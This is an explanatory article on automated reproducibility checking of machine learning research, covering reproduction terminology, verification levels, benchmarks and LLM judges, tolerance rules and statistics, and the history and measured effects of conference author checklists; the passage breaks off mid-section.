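# Automated reproducibility checking of research papers: checklists, released code and pseudocode as verifiable criteria

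## What reproducibility checking is, and what a machine can verify

Automated reproducibility checking uses software to determine, wholly or in part, whether someone else can obtain a published research paper's results again. The software may search the paper for the details needed to repeat the work. It may also run the released code, or write new code from the paper's description, and compare the output with the published numbers. Most of this work concerns machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples. Machine learning papers suit automated checking because their main result is usually a number computed by a program, such as accuracy on a standard test, and in principle another computer can compute it again. Papers in economics and political science that rest on statistical analysis share this property, and researchers have begun to check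 them in the same way.

An artifact is anything released with a paper that its results depend on, such as code, data, logs, or trained model weights (the numbers a model has learned). A criterion is a property of a paper or its artifacts that someone can check as a sign of reproducibility. Examples include a link to code and a listing of the algorithm in pseudocode, a half-formal outline of a program's steps. These criteria are easy to check, but how well they predict whether a result can be reproduced is an empirical question.

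### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining results consistent with those a paper reports, using either the authors' code or newly written code. Replication means testing the paper's claim again with new data. If a paper reports that a program misreads 1% of handwritten digits, getting 1% on the same images is a reproduction, and testing the program on newly collected handwriting is a replication.

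*REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems on social science papers, adopts the division between old and new data from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, then divide reproduction into rerunning the original code, rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description and the original data, and trying other reasonable analyses on that data.

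Under *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a result is reproduced when an independent group obtains it with the authors' artifacts, and replicated when the group obtains it with artifacts it developed completely independently. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round. It did not change the badges on older papers, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "reproduced" badge means now. Some work fits neither term well. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes rerunning original code and data on different machines, in one case running a benchmark for graphics processors on computers without them.

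Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist whose classification later studies have adopted, does not distinguish between the two words. After surveying more than a dozen rival definitions in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) called an experiment reproducible when an independent team can carry it out from whatever documentation the first team shared and reach the same conclusions. Under this definition, the numbers may differ as long as the conclusions are the same.

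The people who build benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, also use "reproduction" and "replication" differently. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses "computational reproducibility" only for rerunning the code and data that a paper's authors provide. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses "replication" when an AI system writes all the code from scratch and may not look at the authors' version. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls both activities reproduction. So rewriting a paper's code and trying it on the original data is replication in *PaperBench* (and, more or less, for ACM), but reproduction in *RECLAIM* and for Kohler and colleagues. Anyone comparing success rates therefore needs to know what the checker had to work with, whichever term is used.

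### What the authors share

Gundersen's classification helps here, because it sorts reproductions by the documentation that the second team uses.

| Type | What the authors share | What the checker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Text only | Obtain data and write the code |
| R2 Code | Text and code | Obtain data |
| R3 Data | Text and data | Write the code |
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | Run the experiment |

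Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, work through a classic case. In 1998 Yann LeCun and co-authors compared types of neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They published the paper and the digits but no code, so anyone who repeats the comparison must program the networks again, which makes the attempt type R3.

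A higher number means the check is easier to do but is a weaker test. Gundersen argues that getting the same answer from the same code and data confirms the finding only for that code and data. A new implementation that leads to the same conclusion shows that the finding does not depend on one program. He sees little if any value in having a second person run identical software on identical hardware.

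The four types leave out trained weights, which matter a good deal in current machine learning. A checker that has the weights only needs to evaluate the model; otherwise it must first train the model, which can take days of expensive computing. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore split what Gundersen would call R4 into papers that release weights and papers that do not.

### Four levels of verification

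What the authors share and how far anyone has checked it are separate questions. Checking has four levels. At the first, the authors declare something; at the second, it is present; at the third, it runs; and at the fourth, its output matches the paper.

A hypothetical paper presents a program that tells diseased tomato leaves from healthy ones in photographs, and reports that the program classifies 91.2% of the test photographs correctly. The authors tick the box for released code on the conference's form, and the paper contains a link, which is enough for level one. The link leads to a page with a title, a license and the words "code coming soon", so the paper fails level two.

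Now suppose the page does hold the scripts and the photographs. The paper passes level two, which a checker can confirm just by looking. It fails level three because the training script crashes after four seconds. The script calls a function that the current version of an image library no longer has, and the authors never recorded which version they used. With the older library, the program trains for six hours and prints 84.7%, not the reported 91.2%. Perhaps the authors got 91.2% by averaging the predictions of five models and released the code for only one. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, warn that authors sometimes use such averaging to raise a published score, barely mention it in the paper and leave it out of the public code. The paper passes level four only when the checker gets 91.2%, or a figure close enough to count.

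The same phrase can describe different levels. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) report that 69% of empirical papers at five AI conferences had open code in 2024. They counted papers that mention a link and did not test the links, so the figure belongs to level one. Salunkhe and colleagues count an artifact as available only if a program can fetch it, which is level two. CORE-Bench mentions reproducibility in its title but is at level three, because Siegel and colleagues took their answer key from their own successful runs of each paper's code. They state that they did not set out to check the results printed in the paper.

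ACM's badges are similarly graded. According to sysartifacts' *Badges*, one certifies that the artifacts are in a public archive, the next that they are complete and can be exercised, and the last that another team used them to obtain the paper's main results.

Passing a lower level may not be a good predictor of passing the next one. Starace and colleagues scored AI systems on whether their code looked like a correct implementation, and separately on a fuller test that also covered whether the code ran and the results matched. For the one model whose figures they give, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, which they call weak.

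### Why the checking is being automated

Reproducibility checking is being automated mainly because there are too many papers to check by hand. Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) allowed 40 hours to reproduce each paper manually and ran out of time on 12 of the 22 they attempted. At 40 hours each, reproducing the 2024 papers would take one person about 240 years of full-time work.

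Even just reading papers to check them against criteria is slow by hand. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 papers, whereas the manual study that supplied most of their criteria covered 400. Partial automation also saves time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment with 20 machine learning and social science papers (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). People who worked with an AI system took less than half as long as people who worked alone. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit unfinished.

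### Agents, scaffolds and judges

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or install a program by itself. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the output, often an error message, to the model as text. This repeats until the model stops or its budget runs out. In RECLAIM, each agent gets the paper, links to whatever the authors released, a command line and a fixed amount of time on graphics processors. It has to install the software, fix what breaks and decide how to use that time.

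The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, and it can greatly affect results. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench with 39 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting solved 20 tasks in one scaffold and 37 in another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in the first scaffold, so GPT-5.4's lower score there was not simply due to a bad scaffold. Kohler and colleagues also found that results depended on the pairing of model and scaffold. A success rate for GPT-5.4 is therefore hard to interpret if the scaffold is not named.

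When an agent finishes, it leaves behind code, logs and usually a report on its own success, and someone must grade them. A short conventional program can check whether two numbers agree, and Kohler and colleagues compare their tables this way, cell by cell. But to judge whether 300 lines of code implement the method in section 3 of a paper, the grader has to read them. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so they turned to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades in place of a human. Their judge receives the paper, one requirement and the relevant files, and returns a pass or a fail. The judge in RECLAIM is instructed to treat the agent's own report as unverified claims.

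### How to measure a checker's mistakes

Judges make mistakes, and so do programs that read papers for criteria. The usual way to measure the mistakes is to compare the program's answers with human ones. Say a program reads 100 papers, of which 50 really contain a link to code. It answers "yes" for 40 papers, and 36 of those answers are right. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are right, 36/40 = 0.90. Recall is the share of the true cases that it found, 36/50 = 0.72. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which lies nearer to the lower figure than an ordinary average does:

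F1 = 2 × (0.90 × 0.72) / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80

F1 does not count correct "no" answers, so a useless program can score high. If 90 of the 100 papers contain a link, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. Coakley and colleagues guarded against this by dropping criteria where one of the two answers was too rare. Of the remaining criteria, they kept only those on which their language model reached an F1 of at least 0.75 against hand-labelled papers.

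Starace and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for LLM judges on individual requirements, and Salunkhe and colleagues report 0.82 on the verdict that a result reproduced. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.82 means that human graders marked nearly one in five of the results the LLM judge passed as not reproduced.

### Reproducible and correct

Suppose the tomato paper passes all four levels and the checker gets exactly 91.2%, but the photographer took ten pictures of every leaf and the authors shuffled all the pictures before dividing them into a training set and a test set. Most leaves in the test set then also appear in the training set, and the program may have learned to recognize particular leaves instead of the disease. Anyone who runs the code will get the same number, even though the program may be worthless in another farmer's field.

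This is called data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their real cases resemble the invented one. A study of tissue samples had observations of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Another study predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, and by May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

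Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed the literature on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All of those papers suffered from leakage, and correcting it eliminated the advantage. Nobody could have found the errors without the code and data, which is a good argument for releasing both, even though release guarantees nothing.

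Kapoor and Narayanan argue for a broader definition of "reproducible", which requires that a finding's code and data be available and that its analysis be correct. Under the narrower definition, a paper with an outright bug would pass. Their concern is fair, but using one word for both requirements has a drawback, because checking them takes different work. A program can establish that rerunning the code gives 91.2% again, but judging whether an input is legitimate for a given prediction takes knowledge of the field, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

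A failed reproduction doesn't prove an error either. The 2023 review by Gundersen and colleagues cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one model gave test accuracies from 9% to 99%, so an honestly reported result can fail level four by chance. In Gundersen's account, a successful reproduction gives more reason to trust the conclusion drawn from that experiment, but only a different experiment can add evidence for the hypothesis behind it.

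## Fixing in advance what counts as a successful reproduction

Suppose the checker of the tomato paper gets 89.9% instead of the reported 91.2%. Someone who wants to finish the job may call that close enough, and someone who distrusts the authors may not. If the script prints the accuracy of five versions of the model, the checker could also pick one that happens to reach 91%. To keep the result from influencing the standard, the checker has to choose four things before running anything: the claim to test, the experiment that supports it, the metric (the quantity to compare, here accuracy) and the tolerance (how far the new number may be from the reported one and still count as a match).

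### Why "reproduce this paper" is not a checkable task

The papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce contained between 1 and 68 experiments each, counting one method run on one dataset as one experiment. An instruction to reproduce a paper with several experiments doesn't specify which ones matter or how many must be reproduced successfully.

*Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on automated reproduction lacks a shared definition of its task. PaperBench grades each attempt against a rubric, a list of weighted requirements that people wrote for that one paper. In REPRO-Bench, an agent gives each paper a score from 1 to 4, and the middle scores depend on what counts as a "minor" inconsistency. Success on one benchmark can't be compared with success on the other, and every new paper in PaperBench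 needs a new rubric.

Their alternative is to describe any empirical study as a graph that links hypotheses to the experiments that test them. Each experiment applies a method to input data and produces outcomes, an analysis turns the outcomes into results such as averages or statistical tests, and an interpretation is a judgment of whether the results support the hypothesis. A reproduction attempt can then be scored by how much of the graph it reproduces. People who repeat a study by hand may interpret its results differently from the original authors and still find support for the hypothesis. Snelleman and colleagues consider that freedom a problem in an automated check, so they keep the interpretations more or less fixed.

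To test whether a machine can fill in the graph, they gave the PDFs of 20 AI studies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, and asked each study's first author to rate and correct the output. One difficulty was that AI papers seldom state a hypothesis. Most pose a question and report findings, so the model had to write the hypothesis after the fact.

Most of the authors' ratings were positive. In 15 of the 20 studies the model captured every hypothesis and experiment at least to some degree. It did worse on some long papers, finding seven of nine hypotheses in one and one of two in another. The authors' corrections give a less flattering picture than their ratings:

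| Part of the extraction | Share that the authors corrected |
|---|---|
| Wording of a hypothesis | 66% |
| Wording of an interpretation | 24% |
| Link between experiment and hypothesis | 19% |
| Metrics of an experiment | 47% |
| Result values (wrong or missing) | 70% |

Wording changes were light, averaging about 15% of the characters in a hypothesis. The result values were a bigger problem, with 1,103 wrong or missing. Graphs caused some of these errors because the model often took its answer from the surrounding text instead of reading the graph.

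The authors agreed that the model had captured what their studies were about, but a checker needs the exact target number, which the model got wrong more often than anything else. The ratings may also be generous, because 12 of the 20 studies share an author with the paper that evaluates them, and Snelleman and colleagues had used two of the 20 to improve their prompt. They describe their single prompt as simple, and a newer model would probably copy numbers more reliably. Even so, it makes sense for a person to compare the target with the paper before anyone spends days of computing trying to reach it.

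### The match target

Salunkhe and colleagues made the task much narrower. For each of the 100 papers in RECLAIM, they chose one result, the match target, before any agent started work. A language model proposed the target and one of the researchers reviewed it.

Their running example is SharpZO, a method that Yifan Yang and co-authors published in 2025. It adapts a model that handles both images and text to a new task by tuning the model's prompt. It only ever runs the model forwards, so it avoids the backward pass that training normally needs to work out how to adjust each number. The match target has five fields:

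| Field | What it records | Entry for SharpZO |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The setup that produces the value | SharpZO on the model CLIP ViT-B/16, with 16 labelled EuroSAT images per class |
| Metric | The quantity to compare | Test accuracy in percent |
| Value | The reported result | 79.42% |
| Scope | The data or setting that the value covers | The test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images |
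| Kind of bar | What a run must do to pass | Point estimate: land near the value |

The agent receives everything except the configuration. It has to work out from the paper which setup gives 79.42%.

The fields also have to fit together, because otherwise an agent could do everything right and still fail. The instructions for choosing targets include two examples of this mistake. One pairs a reported speedup of 2.37 times with a setting that cannot produce such a speedup. The other pairs a run on a single image collection with an average over 19 benchmarks.

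Salunkhe and colleagues always chose the configuration that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. A smaller experiment often tests the same method with far less compute than the largest model or full set of benchmarks that papers usually highlight. The SharpZO run, for example, takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Under this policy, all 100 targets together need an estimated 1,154 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

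Running the small experiment saves resources, but a pass does not show that the large one would hold up. The target may also be narrower than the claim. Yang and co-authors claim that SharpZO improves prompt tuning, but a run passes if it gets close to 79.42%, even if a rival method would have done just as well.

### How close is close enough

Of the 100 targets, 62 are point estimates like SharpZO's. A run must fall within the tolerance that the paper's authors state, or within 5% of the reported value if they state none. Under the 5% rule, a SharpZO run passes if it scores between 75.4% and 83.4%, so a run that scored 84% would fail even though it did better than the paper.

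A tolerance set as a percentage of the reported value is generous for some metrics and strict for others. For a RECLAIM target of 93.12% classification accuracy, a run with 88.5% passes, although it makes about two-thirds more mistakes. Another target is an optimality gap of 3.25%, which measures how far a program's solutions fall short of the best possible ones. A run passes only if its gap is between 3.09% and 3.41%.

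Another 21 targets require the new method to beat a baseline, an existing method used for comparison. The 5% rule would be a mistake for these targets. If a paper reports 39% for its new method and 35% for the baseline, a checker might get 38% for the new method and 38.5% for the baseline. The new method's score would be within 5% of the published one, even though the method no longer beat the baseline. RECLAIM therefore ignores closeness for these targets and requires only that the new method score higher than the baseline, so 41% against 40% counts as a win. The weakness of this rule is that noise can decide the result when the two scores are close. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win about half the time in a single comparison.

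Most of the remaining targets are thresholds, such as an accuracy above 80%. One concerns the size of an improvement, so the gap between the methods also has to match.

The LLM judge in RECLAIM normally has to use the target chosen in advance as written, but if the paper plainly contradicts it, the judge follows the paper and records the discrepancy for a person to review. This is a sensible way to handle a wrong target, though it means someone should read those records before trusting the verdicts.

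### Judging a whole paper

With a single match target, there is no need to decide how many results must hold up for the paper to count as reproduced, as there was in earlier studies that tried to reproduce entire papers.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, attempted to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. What it took to confirm a claim depended on the claim:

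- If the authors reported a speedup of 700 times, 300 times was enough, because both are in the hundreds. Raff's reason was that such figures depend heavily on how efficiently someone programmed each method.
- If the authors ranked their method against others, 90% of the rankings had to agree. A method that came first on 95% of tasks in the paper had to come first on 85.5% of them in the reproduction. (Raff prints 81%, an arithmetic slip.)
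- As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the reported ones, or better. For results without numbers, such as generated images, he compared by eye.

The rule suits a human expert, who can tell which differences matter. Gundersen and colleagues object that Raff does not explain what counts as a claim or how he evaluated one. This matters because whether a paper reaches 75% depends on how someone divides it into claims. If a paper reports that its method beats its rivals on ten datasets and the reproduction confirms nine, the paper passes with 90% when each dataset counts as a claim, but fails when "our method wins on all ten datasets" counts as one claim.

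Gundersen and colleagues grade each experiment separately. They call an outcome identical if it equals the original, consistent if the numbers differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and a failure otherwise. A paper is a success if all its experiments are identical or consistent, a partial success if only some are, and a failure if none are.

The two rules can disagree about the same paper. Gundersen and colleagues completed all 46 experiments from one 2012 paper; 34 gave identical or consistent results and 12 failed. They called the reproduction a partial success. If each experiment counts as a claim, 74% of the claims were reproduced, and the paper falls one experiment short of Raff's threshold.

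But "partial success" can describe very different results. For another paper, which had 68 experiments, the team finished eight before time ran out. One was consistent and seven failed, and the team also counted this as a partial success. Gundersen and colleagues defend the label by arguing that even one agreement is evidence that the authors documented their work well enough for others to repeat it, and that differences in hardware or software may explain the failures. Readers still need the counts to know how much of a "partly reproduced" paper was reproduced.

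Judging a reproduction by its conclusions allows for differences in the numbers that don't change those conclusions. This is harder to automate, because someone has to decide whether the original and reproduced numbers support the same conclusion. A program can decide this if the checker has already turned the conclusion into a test, such as "method A is more accurate than method B on this dataset".

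### Why repeated runs differ

Any tolerance has to allow for variation, because the same experiment can give different numbers each time. One cause is deliberate randomness. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Changing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, therefore leads to a slightly different model.

Using the same seed does not always reproduce a result, because hardware also affects it. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and another chip may add the parts in a different order. Each training step builds on the one before, so a tiny discrepancy can grow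 until the model classifies some test images differently.

Results can also vary with the software used. A new version of a library may change a default setting or how it does a calculation, and Siegel and colleagues note that authors do not always record which version they used. They also list different processor types and operating systems as obstacles to reproducing a result.

Some results vary much more between runs than others. Accuracy ranged from 9% to 99% across the 16 identical training runs mentioned earlier, while only 17 of the 181 questions in CORE-Bench have answers that change from run to run. That number is low partly because Siegel and colleagues selected papers whose results vary little.

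RECLAIM gives a recent upper limit on how often variation might turn a success into a failure. In 76 of 400 runs (19%), the agent carried out the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of these misses came from the agent's mistakes rather than from seeds and hardware, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines. This uncertainty is large, since the misses outnumber the 73 runs that succeeded.

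Randomness seems to be less of a problem when the test is whether the conclusion holds. Gundersen and colleagues found four papers that did not specify their random seeds or generators, and reproduced all four at least in part.

### Setting the tolerance from repeated runs

Instead of picking a tolerance such as 1% or 5%, a checker can measure how much the result varies. Siegel and colleagues ran the code of each paper in CORE-Bench three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval for each numerical answer. This is the range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. If the results follow a normal distribution, the standard formula is:

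mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results, which measures how widely they scatter. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger when there are fewer runs, because a few runs estimate the scatter only roughly. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new run and the 1/n for uncertainty about the mean.

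Suppose three runs of a program give accuracies of 0.842, 0.848 and 0.839.

- The mean is 0.843.
- The runs differ from it by 0.001, 0.005 and 0.004, so s = √((0.001² + 0.005² + 0.004²) / 2) ≈ 0.0046.
- For three runs, t ≈ 4.30.
- The margin is 4.30 × 0.0046 × √(4/3) ≈ 0.023.

The interval therefore runs from about 0.820 to 0.866. A fixed tolerance of 1% of the mean would run from 0.835 to 0.851, and RECLAIM's 5% from 0.801 to 0.885. The three rules give different verdicts on the same new result:

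| New result | 1% tolerance | Prediction interval | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.849 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.830 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 0.812 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Whether a verdict is right depends on why the checker got 0.830. If it came from an unlucky seed, the 1% tolerance wrongly rejects a faithful reproduction. If the checker's new code omits a step worth one percentage point of accuracy, the prediction interval and the 5% tolerance wrongly accept a faulty one. The checker cannot tell which happened from a single result, but if several more runs of the new code also give about 0.830, a missing step becomes much more likely than bad luck.

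The main weakness of a fixed tolerance is that it does not adjust for noise. The 1% rule rejects about one faithful run in 15 if the true standard deviation is 0.0046, and two in five if it is 0.01.

The prediction interval adapts to the noise, but it is very wide when calculated from only three runs, so a real drop of two percentage points can go unnoticed. Thirty runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval of 0.833 to 0.853, almost as narrow as the 1% tolerance. More runs take more computing, which is practical for the short programs in CORE-Bench (all finish within 45 minutes) but not for a model that trains for a week. If a paper reports a single run and the checker doesn't have the computing resources to repeat it, the standard deviation can't be calculated and the checker has to use a fixed tolerance.

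Even a perfect 95% interval rejects one faithful run in 20, and the chance of a false rejection grows when several numbers must all match. With five independent results, a faithful run has a 23% chance of falling outside at least one interval.

Results that never vary cause the opposite problem. Their standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, and an agent that reports 0.84273 fails if the answer key lists 0.843. When Nadgir and colleagues corrected CORE-Bench, they had to widen the intervals to accept unrounded answers and allow a tiny margin for values at the edge.

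## Author checklists and what their answers have shown

Once a checker has fixed the match target, the next step is to find out whether the paper gives enough detail to attempt it. At many conferences, authors have already answered this question on a checklist, which covers whether the paper reports things like its data, computing hardware and the variation between runs. The answers take almost no effort to collect, and a program can read them easily. But they are the authors' own description of their paper, so they reach only the first of the four levels of verification.

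### How checklists spread

The idea of an author checklist came from outside computer science. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, mention the checklists that Boeing introduced for pilots in 1935, after a prototype crashed, and those that surgeons use. Their own checklist draws most on the one that the journal *Nature* uses for life sciences papers. They proposed it in late 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, because they kept finding the same gaps in the experimental methods of recent papers. Researchers with accepted papers tried it out in January 2019. For NeurIPS 2019, every author had to complete it twice, on submission in May and again with the final version in October. Around the same time, Gundersen, Gil and Aha (2018), in *On Reproducible AI*, drew up a similar checklist for AAAI, another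 large AI conference, with an example of how to document each item.

Other conferences followed. Coakley and colleagues date the checklists at AAAI and IJCAI to 2021 and the one at ICML to 2023, while ICLR has had only an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a broader one that also covers ethics and effects on society.

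### The current rules

The conferences now differ a good deal in what they demand:

| Conference | Form of the checklist | If authors answer "no" | If authors omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 16 questions, each with a short justification | Acceptable with a good reason | Rejection without review |
| AAAI-27 (submissions in July 2026) | Separate form that reviewers can see | Reviewers weigh reproducibility in the decision | Compulsory, but the instructions name no penalty |
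| ACL conferences (NLP) | Part of the submission form | Acceptable with a good reason | Rejection without review if authors systematically give neither sections nor reasons |
| IJCAI 2026 | A guide for authors and reviewers | No answers to submit | No penalty |
| ICML 2026 | None in the author instructions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Even within one checklist, a "no" can matter more for some questions than for others. NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" on releasing code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code unless it is central to the contribution. But NeurIPS warns that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" when the question is whether the paper discloses what a reader needs to reproduce the main results. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the ACL conferences, requires authors who answer "yes" to cite the section of the paper that contains the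 information.

ICML took a lighter approach from the start. In 2023 it asked authors to check their papers against guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist. In its 2026 instructions, it only encourages authors to submit code, and promises to consider reproducibility and easy access to code when deciding on papers.

### Which items a program could settle

Some checklist items can be checked by searching the paper carefully, but others need an expert. The examples below come from the NeurIPS and ACL checklists and the one AAAI (2025) issued for its January 2026 conference.

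| Item | Source | Can a program settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "names and versions of relevant software libraries and frameworks" | AAAI | Yes, although it may not know which libraries are relevant |
| "details of train / test / dev splits" | ACL Rolling Review | Yes, if it only has to find them |
| "the number of algorithm runs used to compute each reported result" | AAAI | Mostly, but it must match runs to results |
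| "error bars suitably and correctly defined" | NeurIPS | Only whether there are error bars |
| "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results" | NeurIPS | No, short of attempting the reproduction |
| Code "will be made publicly available upon publication" | AAAI | Not until publication |

The most useful thing to check is whether a paper contains everything needed to reproduce its results, but this is also one of the hardest checks to automate. A language model can at least attempt the checklist items that need judgment, and NeurIPS tried out a language-model assistant for authors in 2024.

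A program that finds a required statement in a paper can't always tell whether it is true. AAAI's checklist asks whether the paper states how many values the authors tried for each hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. A program can find the sentence "we tried five learning rates", but only the authors' records could confirm the number.

The answers can also be ambiguous. At NeurIPS, "N/A" means either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. A program therefore has to read the justification as well as the answer to tell a theory paper with no experiments from an experimental paper with missing details.

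### The answers at NeurIPS 2019

NeurIPS 2019 received 6,743 submissions. For 97% of them, authors said they clearly described their mathematical setting, algorithm or model. Pineau and colleagues expected every paper to do this, and suspect that the other 3% reflects how authors read the question. For 89% of submissions, authors said they described how they ran their experiments, and for 87%, that they clearly defined the measure they reported.

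In 36% of submissions, the authors judged that error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. Many of these papers presumably did contain experiments. The lack of error bars is an important omission for a checker who has to set a tolerance for reproduced results.

Pineau and colleagues could compare only the answer about code with an outside observation. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission. At least one reviewer agreed that the code was there for 71.5% of those papers, leaving roughly 750 for which no reviewer confirmed the claim. Some of these claims may have been true, since reviewers can easily miss a file. Only 2,255 of the 5,298 reviews that reported code came from someone who had looked at it. Still, whether a paper comes with code is among the simplest questions on the form. Pineau and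 colleagues list the accuracy of the other answers as an open question.

For many of the questions, papers with "yes" answers tended to have higher acceptance rates, and a "no" was not associated with a higher rate on any question. Other factors, such as a paper's topic, could explain the pattern. For some questions about figures and tables, papers with "not applicable" answers also had unusually high acceptance rates. If reviewers favored theory papers, this would happen even if nobody read the checklist.

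When asked whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission, 34% of reviewers said yes. The other 66% includes both reviewers who said no and reviewers who said they had not read the answers. Reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues consider encouraging, but reviewers may equally judge a checklist more favorably when they like the paper.

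### Ten thousand checklists from NLP conferences

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzes a larger set of answers, from 10,405 checklists at four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. It excludes papers that their authors withdrew or the organizers rejected without review. The form had 17 or 18 items, depending on the conference, and 62.7% of all answers were "yes". For two of the conferences, the data also include reviewers' ratings of how reproducible each paper seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

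| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate with a "yes" on an item, against the average of 39.4% | +0.9 percentage points |
| Acceptance rate with a "no" on an item, against the average | −0.7 points |
| Acceptance rate of papers that collected new data, against papers that did not | −5.1 points |
| Acceptance rate of papers with "yes" on every item, against the average | −3.3 to −9.9 points, depending on the conference |
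| Reviewers' reproducibility rating of papers with a code link, against papers without | +0.30 on the five-point scale |

A single "yes" on the checklist made almost no difference to acceptance, but acceptance rose with the total number of "yes" answers. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by that total, it accounted for 53% of the variation in acceptance rates (r² = 0.53). Because this figure describes averages over groups, it doesn't mean that the checklist could predict half of the decisions on individual papers. It also can't show whether better reporting caused the acceptances or whether careful researchers write better papers.

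The rise did not extend to the 664 papers with "yes" for every item, which were accepted less often than average at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors clicked through the form to get it out of the way. Newly collected data may also explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it. One item concerns the description of such data, so answering "yes" to everything includes a claim to have collected some, and papers with new data were accepted about three percentage points less often than the average paper.

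A link to code affected how reproducible a paper seemed to reviewers more than any other checklist item did. Yet papers with and without a link had nearly the same acceptance rate, so reviewers apparently noticed the code but gave it little weight. Fewer than half of authors (45.9%) said they provided a link. If the same share of these claims were wrong as at NeurIPS, the true figure would be about a third.

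Reviewers at the two conferences were fairly positive about the form: 17% found it very useful, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful.

Magnusson and colleagues also examined whether the checklist had improved reporting by comparing 50 papers from a 2018 conference with accepted papers from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Dodge, Smith and three co-authors had checked the 2018 papers by hand for ten of the checklist items in an earlier study. Eight of the ten items had become more common. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the 2018 figures come from people who read the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own work. The answers barely changed across the four later conferences, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stalled.

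### Did papers change after the checklists arrived?

A better test measures papers from before and after the introduction of checklists in the same way. Coakley and colleagues did this in June 2026 with the 56,800 papers from five conferences that their language model had checked. They tracked seven variables from 2014 to 2024: pseudocode, open code, open datasets, data splits, hardware, software versions and experimental setup.

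The analysis fitted two straight lines to the yearly percentages for each variable at each conference, one for the years before the checklist and one for the years after. Each slope shows how fast documentation was improving, in percentage points per year. If checklists help, the second line should be steeper in more of the 35 pairs than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. It was steeper in 15. Chance alone would produce at least that many 84% of the time (p = 0.84), so the test gives no evidence that checklists sped up the improvement.

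Nine of the 35 pairs concern things that the conference's checklist or guideline did not cover, so they are a poor test. Leaving them out hardly changes the result, since 12 of the other 26 pairs steepened. At NeurIPS alone, five of seven pairs steepened, but chance would produce five or more about 23% of the time.

Hardware was the exception. It is the only variable that improved faster at all five conferences:

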